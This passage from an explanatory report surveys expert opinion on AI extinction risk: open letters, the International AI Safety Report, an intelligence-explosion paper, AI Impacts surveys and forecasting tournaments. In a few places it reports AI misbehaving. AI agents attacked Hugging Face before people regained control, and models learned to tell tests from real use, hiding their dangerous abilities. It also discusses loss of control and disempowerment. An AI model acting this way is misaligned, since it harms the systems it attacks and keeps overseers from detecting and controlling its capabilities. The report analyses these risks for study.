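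The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings are possible, because a ban that lifts once developers meet a safety condition is also a safety requirement.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and Steve Bannon were among the first signatories. Bengio, Russell and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The statement had 71,390 signatures at one count, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, and 134,015 at a later one. Most signatories aren't AI researchers, so the total is better evidence of the idea's popularity than of expert opinion.

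Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, but they hadn't signed the new statement when it appeared. In 2023 they could accept that AI might cause extinction without giving up their companies' plans, whereas signing the new statement would have meant asking governments to forbid something those companies were trying to build.

### What a report for governments can say

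The second International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. The report was meant to summarise the evidence for governments without recommending particular policies.

The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause this, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes it harder to discover dangerous abilities before release. They described wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is. Some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously.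 The report gives no probability of its own.

"Current" meant the systems of early 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but people regained control, so the attack is consistent with the finding. It is also evidence of the improvement the experts had described.

These conclusions sound much milder than the open letters, mainly because of how each was written. A few people can draft a letter and collect signatures from others who agree with it, so the list looks unanimous however divided the field is. Bengio couldn't leave out the sceptics in the same way. When contributors to a report disagree about the probability of a disaster, the honest options are to describe the disagreement or give a range, and a range from almost zero to almost certain would be little help to a minister.

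For the same reason, the report's restraint isn't evidence that its contributors think the risk is small. Bengio considers even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable. The report shows better than any letter what experts with different views could all accept, but not how many of them hold each view.

### Employees ask for a brake

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that there was "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

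The letter's signatories called for creating a way to slow AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A signatory could hope that nobody would ever need to use it. The letter doesn't mention extinction.

Amodei signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories a day later. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, considered xAI the one conspicuous absence. His list of prominent signatories includes neither Altman nor Hassabis. Hinton and Bengio are missing because the letter was for company employees.

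An early count that thezvi quotes compares the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough, especially for Google, which has far more employees than the table includes. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten people hadn't signed, although many may have been too busy or nervous to do so. In the copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, which suggests that some employees were worried about putting their names to even a mild request.

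Signatories gave very different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that companies had to slow down together to survive. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon also signed, and their later warnings were far more alarming than anything in the letter.

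Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed the statement because he agreed with it. He believed that the other signatories he knew were sincere too, and suspected that critics accused signatories of ulterior motives partly because the possibility that they were sincere was frightening.

Nate Soares thought the letter played down the danger. It opens by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed", which he called a strange way to describe a technology that some experts give a 2 to 20% chance of destroying civilisation and others give more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. He also thought the public could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, while signatories had the end of humanity in mind.

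thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous on purpose, but he thought this was the right choice because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important people. That is probably true, and it may have made the request more effective. It also makes the letter less useful to somebody trying to find out what the signatories believe about extinction, since Ball and Gao could both sign without settling their differences.

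### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Two months later, 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper about the acceleration that worried the employees. They define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* ("The 'godfathers of AI' are worried that the technology will undergo a dangerous 'explosion'").

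The cause would be the recursive self-improvement that worries Hubinger. Because developers can run many copies of an AI researcher at once, one company might command the equivalent of millions of top researchers. A simple example shows why the speed could change so much. If one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the total time is

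12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

however many generations there are. This can't continue forever in the real world. If experiments on computer chips took at least six months per generation, for instance, development would become twice as fast and then stop accelerating. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute is about how soon limits of this kind would take effect.

The researchers call an explosion uncertain and say that scarce hardware, the difficulty of automating all research, or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026) ("Researchers call for state control"). Their evidence that it might happen includes Anthropic's own figures, in which AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Outsiders can't easily check those figures,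 and the rest of the work may be much harder to automate.

The scholars warn of capabilities arriving faster than society can adapt, of people permanently losing control of AI, and of one company or country gaining decisive power over the others. In the most extreme case, losing control could lead to human extinction, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* ("In an age when AI develops AI, scholars warn of an 'intelligence explosion' and a threat to humanity"). A co-author therefore has to believe only that extinction is possible, not that it is likely.

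The requests are more specific than those in the July letter. The researchers want companies to report how much of their research they have automated, and to let auditors work inside their offices. They also want governments to be able to slow or halt work that fails safety standards, and to prepare emergency plans before an explosion starts. Stan (2026) took her title, *The window for action may close*, from the warning that it may be too late to act afterwards.

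Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed in a personal capacity, so their employers haven't promised to do any of this. LeCun again didn't take part. Several other signatories had put their names to earlier warnings. Dawn Song, for example, had signed the 2023 sentence as a Berkeley professor, helped write the *Science* paper, and signed the July letter as a vice-president at Meta. Adding up the signatures on all these texts would count her four times.

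## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

Survey organisers can choose whom to invite and ask for a probability, unlike the drafters of an open letter. In the largest regular survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad at 5% in 2023 and 10% at the end of 2024. People who work on AI safety give much higher figures.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. Müller and Bostrom had surveyed experts earlier, because some people worried about superintelligence and others dismissed it as science fiction. In their results, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050.

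### Who gets an invitation

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, whatever their research topic. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at six of these venues and found email addresses for 20,066. About 1,600 of the addresses didn't work. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%.

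Yoshua Bengio was one of the respondents, and he let AI Impacts publish his name. AI Impacts gave his answers no more weight than those of a student with one accepted paper.

The full survey is too long for one person, so each participant gets a random selection of the questions. One of the questions is about extinction and comes in three versions. Each version goes to a randomly chosen group, so a big difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the wording.

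This arrangement has misled some readers, who saw that only about a quarter of participants answered a particular question about extinction and thought the rest had skipped it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the rest got another version. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the final page.

### Three versions of one question

In each version, AI Impacts asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only the cause and the period varied. These are the 2023 results, with the shares in the last column from the peer-reviewed version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025):

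| Cause | Period | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None given | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None given | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are far above the medians because some people gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first version ran from 0% to 70%. The 5% figure is therefore the median of answers that varied widely.

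The second row is odd because people gave higher answers to the narrower question. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The same thing happened in 2022, when the mean was 20.5% for the narrower question and 15.7% for the broader one, so it probably isn't a fluke. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps mentioning a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

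The third row makes more sense, because adding a limit of 100 years lowers the mean. It falls only from 16.2% to 14.4%, which suggests that these researchers see most of the danger in the next century.

Every participant was also asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five possible outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, lower than the means in the table even though this question was about a world with very powerful AI. Having to share the 100% among five outcomes may have held the highest answers down.

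Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines in January 2024 described the survey's findings as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment, which the question also covers. Grace says she can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She suspects it may be a small part, because some participants wrote comments about other disasters.

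### What changed between 2016 and 2024

| Survey | Participants | Median for the worst outcomes | Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% (first version) | 2042 |

The fourth report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 and uses answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid", 2026) gives the main results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the first version of the extinction question, the median rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean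 from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. The median moved more because people like round numbers. Hardly anyone answers 7%, so the median tends to stay at 5% until about half of the group says 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the first version of the question already said 10% or more, so an increase of a few percentage points was enough to move the median. With all three versions combined, that share rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Of the 2024 participants, 26% gave the worst outcomes at least a 25% chance.

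All the respondents answered before any of the 2025 and 2026 AI models came out. They hadn't seen the attack on Hugging Face or the Royal Society mathematicians' letter. The results appeared in the same month as the front-page warnings, but they are evidence of what researchers thought 21 months earlier.

The same researchers may not be more worried now, even if they expect powerful AI sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and researchers brought forward their forecast for machines that can do every task by 13 years. But their answers about extinction barely changed, and on the question with five outcomes, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to the worst one fell from 48% to 38%.

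Researchers also disagree about what to do. In 2024, 34% of participants said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower progress would, and 29% chose the current speed. Support for "much slower" progress had grown from 5% to 9%. Participants agreed far more about safety research, which 72% wanted society to give a higher priority.

### Do worried people answer more often?

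When Grace presented the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum (Grace 2024, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*), a reader called lilly objected in a comment that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks and may never have opened the survey. If unconcerned researchers were less likely to respond, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It offered $50 for taking part, because payment had brought in many more replies in a trial run. Some people may have recognised Grace's name or guessed the subject from her organisation, but when she tried different logos on the 2022 invitations, the response rate hardly changed.

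She also looked at the participants who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. These people had discussed the subject a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were afraid. Their median answer was also 5%.

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much damage non-response could do. If 15% of the people contacted replied, and 47% of those gave the risk as 10% or more, then the worried repliers alone are

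0.15 × 0.47 ≈ 7%

of everybody contacted. Suppose the true share of worried researchers was 10%. Then about 70% of them must have replied, compared with about 9% of their colleagues, to an email that didn't mention danger. That is very hard to believe.

A smaller bias is much more plausible, and it could still matter. Suppose 40 out of every 100 researchers would say 10% or more, and that 20% of them reply, compared with 12% of the rest. About eight of the 15 replies would then come from the more worried group, so 53% of participants would say 10% or more. The survey's median would be at least 10%, while the median for all 100 researchers would be lower. Non-response therefore can't account for all of the concern, but it could account for the difference between a median of 5% and one of 10%. The share of addresses that produced a reply also fell, from about 14% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, so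 some of the apparent increase in worry might come from a change in who answered.

Another bias may have made the 2023 estimates too low, because people who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than other respondents. AI Impacts also thinks that the 2024 survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where the survey finds participants. It is not known whether this raises or lowers the estimates.

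### How much expertise is behind the answers?

Grace's best reply to the worry about non-response is that people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else. If so, the 5% median reflects little expert study of the risk. Only about 10% of the 2023 participants said they had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. Any higher estimates could mean that studying the danger makes it seem worse, or that people who find the idea alarming keep thinking about it.

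Critics also suspect that people write 5% when they just mean "very unlikely". Someone who isn't used to probabilities might put 5% for something they would really give one chance in a million. Grace and her colleagues cite an experiment that lends some support to this. In it, some college graduates gave the risk from AI in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who gave a percentage.

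Grace answers that a researcher who means almost zero can write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how such a researcher would arrive at 5%. She also asks what answers of 10% or 50% would mean if 5% meant one in a million. She is probably right that the answers don't all stand for tiny probabilities. But the experiment shows that the form of a question can change people's answers enormously, at least when they have no settled opinion. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

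Expertise in machine learning doesn't make someone good at predicting the future, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In their survey, the answers depended on how the question was asked. When they asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do every task within a given number of years, the answers implied an even chance after 34 years. When they asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance, the answer was 17. The combined forecast also gave an even chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so these dates should be close together.

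In at least one forecast, the researchers seem to have badly underestimated how fast their own field would move. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of proving theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals within about 22 years. Less than three years later, the signatories of the Royal Society letter judged AI models to be at the level of top mathematicians in many parts of the subject. This is a good reason not to treat the researchers' probabilities as measurements, though it doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger.

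Grace still thinks the guesses are worth having. People used to claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, which would be very reassuring if true. The surveys show that the claim is false, as long as participants reported their opinions honestly, whether or not those opinions are accurate.

### Does knowing more make researchers more worried?

Severin Field designed his 2025 survey to find out why experts disagree. He asked 111 AI experts whether they knew certain ideas from AI safety, what they thought of common objections, and how they reacted to arguments for concern. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. LeCun's statements fit the first view fairly well, and Hinton's fit the second.

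Most of the experts Field surveyed (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Hinton and Bengio's argument about useful subgoals. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concluded that people who want to explain AI safety should start with the basic concepts.

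Some sceptics may be sceptical because they haven't heard the arguments, but ignorance can't be the whole explanation, since LeCun has debated the subject with Bengio for years and still isn't worried. The worry could also come first, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. A researcher may also understand that a robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, but not know that there is a term for this.

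Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on these figures. The comparison between clusters is less certain because each cluster is smaller than the full sample.

### Is catastrophe what they worry about most?

A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, with more than 4,000 AI researchers, was larger than AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but its response rate was only 4%. In response to an open question about their main concern, only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, according to Portfolio.

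This is consistent with a median of 5% or 10%, since a person can think extinction is possible and still worry more about something else, but it does seem strange. Someone who really believed there was a 10% chance of AI killing everyone would surely count it among her main worries. Perhaps many researchers are thinking of disempowerment in the distant future. Or perhaps they came up with the percentage for the survey, and it has little effect on how they otherwise think about AI.

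Other answers to AI Impacts' surveys fit the second explanation. In 2024, 83% of participants said that AI's ability to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but fewer than half said the same about a powerful AI with the wrong goals. In 2023, more than half thought that people's concerns about future AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. The participants also judged how likely advanced AI was to have each of 11 traits by 2043, and the median answer was less than an even chance only for taking actions to gain power. Many of them apparently see a real chance of catastrophe but doubt a central step in the usual argument for it.

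Results from older surveys also depend on what researchers were asked. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median probability given for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents could call either a 1% or a 30% chance "plausible", so the 36% figure can't be compared directly with probability estimates.

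The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, after the September warnings. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about the biggest risk of AI") reports that 30% of them found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not plausible at all. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is very small, and "major risk" could mean much less than extinction, but the poll does give some evidence of researchers' views after the events of 2026.

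### Choosing the experts

In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, answered a similar survey question. The 59 who agreed to have their answers shared gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports still higher answers from the audience at an event at Harvard.

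*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found a median answer of between 40% and 60% before the event began, and a mean of 50.5%.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023, next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Published AI researchers, 2024, no period | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | 40–60% | 50.5% |

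The Harvard audience wasn't chosen for expertise, and its question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of a blank space. But its answers were probably high mainly because people who attend an evening event on AI risk tend to be worried about it already.

The safety leaders know the arguments much better than that audience or most machine-learning researchers do. But people who look into AI risk and decide it's negligible are unlikely to make a career of it, so the leaders' median of 25% partly reflects who enters the field.

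Ordinary AI researchers aren't neutral judges either. Some may ignore the danger to feel good about their work, as Bengio thinks he did, and others who become seriously worried stop building AI, which removes them from the next survey. The true risk may not lie between the two groups' estimates. Trained forecasters, who belong to neither group, give much lower figures than both.

Interviews with insiders are even more prone to selection bias. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at the first two, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former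 researcher at big AI labs"), Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews help explain why these people are worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many of their colleagues agree.

In November 2026, Kauk put the first version of AI Impacts' question to 241 language models instead of researchers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published surveys. If so, asking a chatbot for a second opinion on the researchers' estimates may just return the same estimates.

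## What do trained forecasters estimate, and can such numbers be trusted?

Trained forecasters think an AI catastrophe is much less likely than AI experts do. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, which is a reason to take their lower figure seriously. But AI has since improved faster than either group expected, and nobody has found a way to check a forecast of extinction.

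### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The psychologist Philip Tetlock was one of the organisers. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and let the two groups converge on good estimates.

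Participants worked in teams over four stages, explaining their forecasts to each other and revising them. The institute paid for accuracy and gave prizes for good written explanations, so participants could also earn money by helping others forecast better. They had far more time and reason to think than a researcher filling in a survey.

Paying people for accuracy is hard when the answer won't be known until 2100. For forecasts about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and earns more for predicting it well. The idea is that careful people should get close to the truth, so working out the truth is a good way to predict their answers. But a participant can also do well just by knowing what her colleagues tend to believe. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts mainly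 because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and have discussed forecasts together a lot.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
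| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Neither definition covers disempowerment, which AI Impacts counted in its surveys of researchers, so the tournament's 3% and the surveys' 5% are answers to different questions.

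The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They put the chance of extinction from natural causes at 0.0043%. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

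### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They think it makes more sense if people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and felt freer to do so about the distant future because they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everybody else was.

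The first of these facts has an innocent explanation. A person who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2050s should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the end of the century. The second is harder to explain away. A person can be right about AI and still misjudge her colleagues, but good judgement about AI ought to come with some sense of what they think.

Participants gave more mundane explanations in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One said their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details of their forecast. Another doubted that comment threads were a good way to argue about anything so complicated and had wanted to set up calls.

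The two groups also differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risk.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it recruited 11 people who were concerned about the risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to work together to find out why they disagreed. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the dispute wasn't due to a lack of information or of contact with the other side, since the participants got a great deal of both and their beliefs didn't shift dramatically. The peer-reviewed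 version is Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. One person might reason that humanity has survived so far, that most predictions of its end have been wrong, and that society usually has time to adjust to new technology. She would want very strong evidence before making an exception for AI. Another might start from the argument about what a system much more capable than people would do, and find no reassurance in earlier false alarms about other things. They could read the same news for years without their views converging.

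There was already a hint of this in the tournament, where the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. They therefore expected much the same near future, even though they disagreed sharply about the long term.

The superforecasters and experts also disagreed when they assumed the same technology. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the experts it rose from 2% to 6%. The later question, unlike the earlier one, didn't specify what would cause the extinction. Still, the experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption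 and six times afterwards, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive accounts for only a modest part of the gap.

### What the 2026 panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

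Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected it to involve cyberattacks, or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An event can qualify through damage alone, so the 62% can include events in which nobody dies.

The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, which today would be more than 830 million people. It asked this under different assumptions about how fast AI improves up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

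| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, so it isn't the experts' overall forecast. In the rapid scenario, they give a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and the median expert attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

The probability falls steeply as the harm gets worse. The panel's published results don't include extinction, but the 2022 tournament can fill in the rest:

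| Outcome by 2050 | Year of forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2026 | 62% | 70% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 2022 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 2022 | 1.1% | 0.03% |

The superforecasters consider the smallest disaster slightly more likely than the experts do, but their figure for a catastrophe is about a seventh of the experts' figure, and for extinction it is less than a thirtieth. They doubt that a bad event would keep getting worse until hardly anybody was left, though they don't seem to think AI is safe. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel reasoned that smaller disasters would lead governments to step in before the death toll reached 10%. Others, in the earlier tournament, pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to use resources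 to kill them.

The table mixes forecasts made four years apart by different groups, so the exact ratios don't mean much. The steep drop in probability as outcomes get worse is real, though, because it appears within the 2022 forecasts alone. Quoting the 62% as evidence that experts expect doom overstates the forecast probability by a factor of more than ten if doom means the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and by more than fifty if it means extinction.

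### A good record on other questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

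Individual forecasters were still no more accurate than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions favored these rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than predicting that the trend would continue.

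Their worst surprises were in AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

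Superforecasters averaged 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who have the best general record, did so by more. Both were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underestimate every technology.

The superforecasters' 0.38% should probably be higher if it rested partly on AI staying weak for decades, but their own answers limit how much higher. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their median was still only 1%, about four times as high as before and a tenth of the lower end of Hinton's range. Some of them may have imagined AGI arriving close to 2070, which would leave only 30 years for it to cause extinction by 2100, and the same people gave 3% for extinction by 2200. Even so, most of their scepticism is about what AI would do to us, and no mathematics test can show whether they are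 right about that.

For the same reason, the experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are right about extinction. If someone predicted both rapid progress and great danger, only the first prediction has been confirmed so far. The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that two forecasting groups with very good recent results, Samotsvety and Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but he admitted that he was relying on very few examples.

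Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on the format in which people give them. The experiment in which graduates gave much lower answers in the form "1 in X" was part of the tournament's research. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker for superforecasters, who are more fluent in probabilities, and for experts, who mostly had settled views. A reader replied that even if the format lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold rather than a millionfold, the difference would still be enormous.

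The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. The outcome will be better evidence about the timing of AGI than about its danger.

### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on any of these numbers. They call the tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, but say even the best forecasters have too little evidence to work with. A forecaster who wants to convince a doubter can count similar past cases, deduce a probability from an accepted theory, or appeal to her own record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

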